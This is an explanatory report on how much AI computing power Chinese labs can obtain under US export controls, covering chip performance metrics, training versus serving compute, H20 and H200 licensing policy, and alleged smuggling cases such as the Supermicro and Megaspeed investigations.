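# How much computing power Chinese AI labs have under US export controls, and how they divide it between training and serving users

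## What compute is and what an AI lab uses it for

Compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China. Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models anyway. Hardly any AI company, Chinese or American, publishes how much compute it has, where all of it comes from, or how it is divided between making new models and answering users. Outsiders can only estimate these figures, and understanding the estimates requires some idea of what the chips do.

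The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) gives the top speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts usually use as a yardstick, as 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Real jobs never reach that speed. The share they reach is called utilisation, and it might be 40 per cent for a well-run training job.

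### Chips, clusters and memory

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Software cuts text into tokens (short words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and multiplies those by the parameters, which are arranged in large tables. Most of these multiplications do not depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few fast units that can each do almost any task, whereas a graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simple units that do the same calculation on different numbers. Nvidia first built GPUs for video games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of GPUs in AI to the fit between their parallel hardware and the multiplication of tables.

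Training sets the model's parameters. The model predicts the next token in a text, and the software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This repeats for trillions of tokens. A single chip has too little memory for this and would take too long. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and Tsinghua University, describes a model with 744 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 19 chips just to hold the model, and training needs several times more memory for its working data. The fairly ordinary training run worked out below would take one H100 nearly four centuries.

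So labs link thousands of chips and split the work. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text, then all the groups must exchange their corrections before the next step. The cables and switches that carry this traffic are a major expense. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip stocks, networking equipment brings in 15 to 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and most of the chips go into servers of eight or racks of 72. Ten thousand chips in one well-connected building are much more useful for training than ten thousand spread over fifty sites, though the scattered chips can still serve users.

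Unlike training, generating text strains the chip's memory more than its arithmetic units. When a user sends a prompt, the model can process all of its tokens at once. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) liken this stage to training, because arithmetic speed is often the limit. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every new token.

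A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token has to fetch 80 gigabytes from memory to generate one token for one user. This takes about 24 milliseconds at the H100's memory speed of 3,350 gigabytes per second, while the arithmetic takes 0.08 milliseconds. The arithmetic units, which are the expensive part of the chip, are idle for the rest of the time. Spreading the model over several chips shortens both times but doesn't change their ratio. Operators avoid some of this idle time by serving many users together, so that each fetch is shared by the whole batch. But each conversation also has a cache of intermediate results, which the chip must read again for every new token, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out that larger batches don't reduce that part of the load. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 model moves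 roughly 100 times as much data per operation when generating text as when processing a prompt.

This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. A chip with mediocre arithmetic speed and good memory can therefore be decent for generating text but poor for training.

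### Three uses, and one that blurs the line

AI labs use their chips for three things: preparatory work, final training runs, and serving, which means running the finished model for users. The first two together make up development compute, and Denain and Wu (2026) separate them in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Before a lab trains the model it will release, it runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic training data, tests ideas that mostly fail, and trains whole models that nobody outside the lab will see.

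The final training run takes a small share of what a lab spends on development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that it took 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese labs. These estimates have wide error bars, but if they are even roughly right, the cost of a final run is a bad guide to what a model cost to develop, because it leaves out most of the spending.

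Ma and Patterson contrast training, which takes weeks, with serving users, who need a response within seconds, so a lab has to keep enough chips ready for its busy hours. The same GPUs can do either job, so the more of them a lab uses for serving, the fewer it has for training.

"Inference" means running a trained model. It used to mean nearly the same thing as serving users, but models now also generate their own training material during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows the first long pass over existing text and teaches them to reason. The model gets a problem, such as a mathematical one with a known solution, and writes several answers. A checker scores them, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. The adjusted model then starts on the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language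 Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a generate–evaluate–update loop. Old answers become outdated as the model changes, so it has to keep generating new ones throughout this stage.

This training requires the model to generate a lot of text. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI and Tsinghua, gives 8 to 16 answers per problem as typical, and some answers in its workloads run to 96,000 tokens. If all the answers to a problem earn the same score, the model learns nothing from them, as Gholipour and colleagues explain, but the lab has still used computing power to generate them. Qin and colleagues timed three real workloads and found that generation took between 63 and 87 per cent of each round, with the highest share for Kimi K2, Moonshot's model of over a trillion parameters. For part of that time most of the chips sit idle,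 because a few very long answers are still running near the end of the round.

The share of reinforcement learning time spent generating answers depends heavily on their length. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49 per cent with short, production-style responses and 58 per cent with longer ones, and they cite earlier studies that range from 70 to over 90 per cent. Reinforcement learning is only one part of development, but a lab could still have thousands of chips running inference without serving any users. Chips with good memory but weak arithmetic, which seem suited to serving, can therefore also do much of the work of developing a reasoning model. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the slowness of answer generation to the same memory speed limit that slows ordinary serving.

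### Two rules of thumb

Two formulas turn the size of a model into a number of operations:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

serving FLOP = 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

These approximations come from work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) treats them as standard. The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in for every token. Training includes these two operations, then works backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward step takes about twice as much computation, or 4 more operations, which brings the total to 6.

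The word "active" matters because most large Chinese models now use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the parameters into many blocks and sends each token through only a few. Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. *LARK* (2026) lists the later GLM 5.3 at 40 billion active parameters too. The larger version of DeepSeek's V4 uses 49 billion and the smaller one 13 billion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

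So 40 billion active parameters is a realistic size for an example. Suppose that a lab trains such a model on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.8e24 for short.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s together perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish the run in two weeks, using 3.4 million chip-hours. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run costs between $5 million and $10 million. GLM-5 itself was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which by the same formula takes 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 20 days on the same chips.

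Forty per cent may be too high for a Chinese lab. Denain and Wu use 15 to 35 per cent for this kind of training because they assume the chip is the H800, a variant for the Chinese market with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. At those rates, the two weeks become 16 to 37 days.

Now let users have the model. Once it has processed 60 trillion tokens for them, the lab has spent

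2 × 40 billion × 60 trillion = 4.8e24 FLOP,

exactly what the training took. This holds for a model of any size: serving catches up with the final run when users have put three times the training tokens through it.

The same number of operations takes more chip time in generation than in training, because chips generating tokens spend time waiting for data from memory, which lowers their utilisation. At 10 per cent utilisation, the same 10,000 H100s would need eight weeks to generate those 60 trillion tokens. The true figure is very uncertain. For reinforcement learning, where most of the time goes into generation, Denain and Wu give 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. The Kimi K2 timings also suggest that utilisation is lower during generation. If training used every generated token once, generation would account for a quarter of the operations (2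 out of 8), but it took 87 per cent of the time. By this rough estimate, the chips performed operations more than twenty times faster while training than while generating.

The serving formula leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so its estimate is too low for very long documents. The estimate can be far too high for AI agents that work through many steps, because the software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the system can read the old part from a cache instead of computing it again. In *LARK*'s experiments, in which models wrote GPU programs and tried to prove them correct, the models' output was between 0.7 and 2.4 per cent of their input, measured in tokens, and most of the input was old dialogue read from the cache. A company that announces trillions of tokens a day may be counting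 these cached tokens.

The two budgets also affect each other. Every active parameter adds to the computation needed for each user request, so the more use a lab expects, the more reason it has to train a smaller model on more text. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* calculates how much smaller the model should be.

### Counting different chips together

Most labs have more than one kind of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip runs at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems counts as 2.53, so a thousand of each would total about 3,200 H100e.

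AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* instead starts from total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the US export rules. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 at either its 8-bit or its 16-bit speed. Some analysts prefer to count in B300-equivalents, named after a faster Nvidia chip, which gives smaller numbers for the same stock of chips.

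All these units leave out memory. The H200 is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which makes it better at generating text, but it still counts as one H100e. The figures are good for rough sizes, but a single number isn't enough to compare different kinds of chips carefully.

### The labs

China has two kinds of AI developer. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are conglomerates that make their money mainly from online shopping, video, games, advertising and cloud services. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are specialist labs, much smaller companies focused on building models. Z.ai and MiniMax disclose more than the conglomerates do, because they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish accounts. Denain and Wu conclude from these accounts that MiniMax gets all its development compute from cloud companies and that Z.ai gets most of its compute for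 development the same way.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five American labs in the comparison were using at the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The estimates are very uncertain (Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million), and they go out of date quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

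These figures count the chips that a lab uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few. OpenAI was probably the largest user of the five, yet Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts its share of the world's working AI compute at only 10 to 15 per cent. China's total stock of chips therefore doesn't measure how much compute DeepSeek or Moonshot can put into a model.

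How much compute have Chinese labs obtained through legal purchases, smuggling, rented data centres abroad and Chinese chip factories, and how does that compare with what American labs have? How do labs in each country divide their compute between development and serving users? Some observers think that Chinese labs can put a larger share into training because they have fewer requests to answer, and so make up part of the gap. Is that true, would it be enough to matter, and could anyone outside the companies check?

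## What US rules forbid, and which chips China could still buy

US export controls require the seller to get a licence before exporting any chip above certain performance limits, but they do not make it illegal for a Chinese company to own such a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, decides who gets a licence. For most of the time since October 2022, BIS has reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, which means that it refuses unless the applicant gives it a very good reason not to. The limits therefore worked as a ban on everything above them, and what China could buy legally depended on where BIS set the limits and what Nvidia could design to fall just below them.

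When the US government first stopped Nvidia's sales in 2022, it cited the risk that the chips would reach the Chinese armed forces, according to a company filing that Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm* quotes.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 reaches 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, reaches 148 trillion:

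H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

Both chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so their TPP is the same at either length. The formula multiplies by the bit length because otherwise a chip would look twice as powerful whenever its maker quoted the 8-bit speed. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest figure counts, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. It does differ for Nvidia's newest chips. The B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's Hopper generation, is three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Its TPP is therefore 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8.

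If the rules limited only TPP, a manufacturer could split one large chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and the buyer could wire them together. So the rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has a silicon area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4. The H20 uses the same piece of silicon with much of its arithmetic hardware disabled, and its density is 2.9. Nobody with a choice would build a big system out of low-density chips, because they need a lot of expensive silicon for little performance.

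### Chips built to fit: the H800 and the H20

The first rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The H100 and the older A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which had slower links. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold, but it was still legal because its links were below the 600-gigabyte threshold.

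Slow links hamper training, but good software can make up for part of the loss. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s. They also calculate that the B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip in their data, has only 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip the 2022 rule would have allowed.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and brought in performance density. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the thresholds, and a chip now escapes them only if it falls into one of these ranges:

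- TPP below 1,600
- TPP from 1,600 up to 2,400, with a density below 3.2
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density below 1.6

The A800 and H800 did not meet the limits. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 put it just within the second range. The gap between the B300 and the best legal chip grew to 23.6 times by TPP, or about 16 times when both chips use 8-bit numbers.

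TPP counts only arithmetic, and these thresholds don't limit a chip's memory speed. Nvidia's H20 has 85 per cent less arithmetic speed than the H100, but more and faster memory. The last two rows of this table apply the chips' specifications to the previous section's worked example, a model with 40 billion active parameters.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
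| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Time to fetch the parameters for one token | 24 ms | 20 ms | 17 ms |
| Training run of 4.8e24 FLOP on 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation | 14 days | 94 days | 14 days |

The H20 generates text for a single user slightly faster than the H100 does, but it is far worse for training. To do as much training in two weeks as 10,000 H100s, a lab would have to link together about 67,000 H20s.

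The H20's advantage in serving users is also limited. A chip can fetch the model's parameters once for a whole batch of users, but it must do separate arithmetic for each user. By the simplest calculation, which ignores the cache of earlier conversation, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. The H20 is also slow at processing long prompts.

Chinese labs used the H20 for training as well as serving. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, cited reports that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The H20 also suits the text generation that takes up most of reinforcement learning.

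Nvidia's H20 brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, according to *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*, a Reuters report in The Daily Star. That April the Trump administration stopped the sales by requiring a licence, and Nvidia warned that this would cost it $8 billion in revenue the following quarter. Smugglers kept supplying Chinese buyers. In July the administration reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese companies could already get chips at least as good as the H20, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported. The first licences followed in August.

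Chinese officials then raised concerns that the H20 might contain a "backdoor" for remote control, which Nvidia denied, and regulators banned imports of the chip, according to the Institute for Progress. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to the software company VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. That is about 1 per cent of its H20 sales in the quarter before the American ban.

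### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, so it has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, the fastest Nvidia chip that fell below the October 2023 thresholds. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the H200 also gives buyers about twice as much TPP per dollar as the H20 did.

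The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS now weighs each application on its merits instead of presuming denial. The H200 is well within these limits, and AMD's rival MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just within them. Blackwell chips such as the B300, with a TPP of around 56,000, far exceed the TPP limit.

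The seller has to certify a long list of things:

- **Volume.** Exports of a chip model to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped of that model to customers in the United States.
- **Supply.** The sale must not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a better class for American users.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check a sample from each shipment there before it leaves.
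- **Customers.** The buyer may not put the chips to military use, and must screen anyone who will use them remotely. The seller gives BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries.

The volume cap is looser than it sounds because it counts every American shipment since the model went on sale. The 50,000 H200s that the Institute for Progress counted in one data centre of Elon Musk's AI company in June 2025 would by themselves allow 25,000 exports. The conditions on customers depend largely on what the buyer tells the seller and the seller tells BIS. One condition bars cloud customers from sharing the parameters of a model trained on these chips with anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. BIS would probably struggle to detect a breach, since the parameters are just a file.

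The new policy covers only chips that leave from the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, a direct shipment from the factory in Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial, so each H200 has to pass through American territory, where the government also collects its 25 per cent. Sales to Chinese companies' own data centres in other countries also remained under a presumption of denial, so Alibaba could hope for a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou but not in Malaysia. It could still rent another company's chips in Malaysia, at least until BIS restricted this in November 2026.

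### Licensed, shipped and delivered

Before an Nvidia H200 can reach a Chinese data centre, it needs a US licence, then shipment, then the Chinese government's permission to import it. In 2026 most of the chips did not complete all three steps. People who write about H200 sales to China often give only one number, usually the number of licences, which doesn't show how many chips arrived.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reported that companies had applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,000 of them. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* also lists about 150,000 for ByteDance and nearly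 100,000 for the ride-hailing company DiDi. The 879,000 approved chips would provide at least 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power, close to the 1.0 million that Epoch AI estimates for Meta's AI lab at the end of 2025.

The records mark these large orders as "not shipped". Nvidia had hoped to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy, but none had received a chip. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had started but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

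Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China picked up in the quarter to October, reaching $2.4 billion. But Nvidia had already stopped shipping them by the time it announced that figure, and its forecast for the following quarter included no such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

In early November, Reuters reported in an article published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, that about 600,000 H200s that had left the United States were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had entered China through intermediaries.

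These figures are hard to reconcile. An H200 server with eight chips cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China in October 2026, about three times as much as a year before. Even at the earlier price, each chip cost about $37,500, including its share of the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 64,000 chips, which fits reasonably well with several companies getting 10,000 each, but 600,000 chips would cost over $20 billion. Most of the chips in Hong Kong therefore can't have been part of the sales that Nvidia reported for that quarter, and Kessler's remark in July makes it unlikely that many were sold earlier. Buyers may not have paid for them yet, or the number, which comes from two people whom Reuters doesn't name, may be wrong. The number of H200s legally at work in mainland China by November 2026 was probably in the tens of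 thousands, maybe somewhat over 100,000, and certainly far below 879,000.

Chinese officials had been preparing limits on H200 purchases from the start. In December 2025 they asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for, and they considered making companies buy a certain number of Chinese chips with every H200. By July 2026, according to a report by The Information cited by Reuters, officials had told companies they could have limited quantities for training. The total might stay under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

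Beijing seems to think Chinese chips are least able to replace Nvidia's in training, and it rations imports accordingly. An H200 imported on these terms goes to development compute, even if its owner would have preferred to use it for something else.

Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards in 2026, at a total list price of over $35 billion. These cards comply with the export rules without a special licensing policy. They may not all be delivered, and Chinese regulators banned a similar product, the RTX 6000D, in 2025.

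### The dispute over selling

Americans who support selling chips to China and those who oppose it disagree about whether American chips there replace Chinese ones or add to them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks that an Nvidia chip sold to China takes the place of a Chinese one, and that this is good for the United States. He argues that if Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they will learn to write their software for Huawei's chips, and Nvidia's lead could slip. Huang has a financial interest in these sales, since he puts the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. According to Tom's Hardware, officials in Washington similarly concluded that selling the H200 while holding back Blackwell could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that the administration also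 argued that the chips on offer were generations behind.

Some evidence supports this. China's leading labs still used Nvidia chips for their best models in 2026, so they had a dependence on Nvidia that continued sales could preserve. DeepSeek was training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Huang had said this would happen if Nvidia couldn't sell to China. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain tried to keep its textile machinery from foreign rivals during the industrial revolution and failed completely, and they doubt that the gap created by chip controls will last long either.

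One argument against selling the H200 to China is that Chinese factories make few AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in December 2025 that China's output of AI chips in 2026 would be only 1 to 2 per cent of American production. In its view, Chinese companies would buy every chip those factories could make with or without the H200, so each imported chip would add to China's total. It also did not expect exports to slow Chinese chipmakers down, because the government would keep subsidising them and requiring companies to buy from them.

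The think tank then estimated how sales would change the American lead, comparing only the computing power produced in 2026, counted in B300-equivalents, under nine scenarios of Chinese demand and American supply. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 exports, it would get between just over 1 and 6.7 times as much. The size of this drop is much less certain than the drop itself, because it depends on how much China would spend and on whether American labs can use the Blackwell chips' fast 4-bit arithmetic.

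The "generations behind" argument looks weak. The Institute for Progress notes that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. It estimates that China could build H200 clusters as powerful for training as American Blackwell clusters for about 50 per cent more money. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* quotes a letter to Lutnick in which Moolenaar made the same point, that total computing power matters and not the speed of each chip. He had already argued in the H20 dispute that the right comparison is with the best chip China can produce in quantity. The H200 is a big improvement by that standard, since it does arithmetic 32 per cent faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C and its memory is 50 per cent faster.

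Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, objected on military grounds. They argued that H200 licences contradict the export control law, which restricts goods that would significantly help another country's military. According to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, they pointed out that Trump's own Justice Department had called such chips integral to modern military applications. Licensing records later strengthened their objection. Over 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, according to Chris McGuire, a former US official. The Commerce Department replied that its rule had added significant security requirements. The Pentagon's list includes Alibaba and Tencent, whose main business is civilian, so the 30 per cent figure doesn't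 show that the chips would have gone to the army.

Congress has mostly sided with the critics. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In November lawmakers were still considering whether to give themselves the power to block individual licences.

The critics have the better evidence on near-term supply, because imports can't displace chips that factories lack the capacity to make. Applications for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest large unmet demand. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was using 98 per cent of its capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from*.

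The argument about dependence is harder to judge because the Chinese government stepped in before anyone could test it. Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese leaders have decided they can't depend on foreign technology. If he is right, China wouldn't stay dependent on American chips however willing the US was to sell them. But Beijing's refusal suggests that its officials take Huang's argument seriously. If cheap and plentiful H200s posed no threat to Huawei, Beijing would have little reason to leave hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong while Chinese labs were short of chips.

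## Smuggled chips

Chinese buyers who could not get enough powerful chips legally have also bought smuggled ones, and US prosecutors trace some of this trade back to 2023. The first stage is diversion, in which someone buys servers on behalf of a permitted customer, usually in South-East Asia, and sends them on to China with false papers. Brokers and shops in China then resell them. Diversion breaks US law, but reselling the chips inside China is legal, as Epoch AI explains in *Diversion and resale* (2026), so sellers there can advertise openly.

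### Cases of diversion

The largest case concerns servers from Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the company's founders, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-East Asian company to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China.

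The intermediary ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, but not all of them necessarily reached China. The $510 million covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reported that these shipments came just before a planned licence requirement for South-East Asia, which the Trump administration then scrapped. Liaw allegedly wrote, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Prosecutors also allege that the intermediary had no room for so many servers and that most of them went to China. If that is right, servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China.

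The defendants allegedly used dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers that prosecutors think had already left for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, that would be about 17,000 chips.

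Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. No trial has tested the dollar figures, and it isn't clear who ended up with the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

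Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but they could also have been in a warehouse, on their way to a site, or with another permitted buyer. The two counts may also refer to different dates.

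Three governments have looked into it, and none has announced charges against Megaspeed:

- **United States.** The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and it later became a criminal one under the Justice Department, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).
- **Singapore.** Police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence of an offence by the company's former chief executive in connection with the servers' declarations, though they gave her a warning for providing inaccurate information. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) adds that the company and six other people remain under investigation.
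- **Malaysia.** Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the chips had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. His trade ministry is still checking, and denies ever having cleared the company.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. That inventory could answer many of the open questions if anyone outside the company gets to see it. The old count may be out of date. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that the Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments for another eight months.

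Some evidence does suggest that servers went to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed sent some to a technology company in Shanghai, according to PTI's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). Later, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips was found in a Shanghai data centre. Its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack legally to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with Megaspeed's former chief executive, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). However, Gigabyte has not named the customer, and 72 chips are far fewer than 50,000.

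In a smaller American case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid Earthmade over $176 million between January and October 2024. The indictment came almost two years after the last of those payments, and the charges are unproven.

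In one order described in the Earthmade indictment, Lui allegedly bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards an associate allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the order cost about $35,000 per chip, and at that price $300 million would buy around 8,500 H100s. The FBI alleges that Lui sold equipment to the Chinese government, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), so it may never have reached an AI lab.

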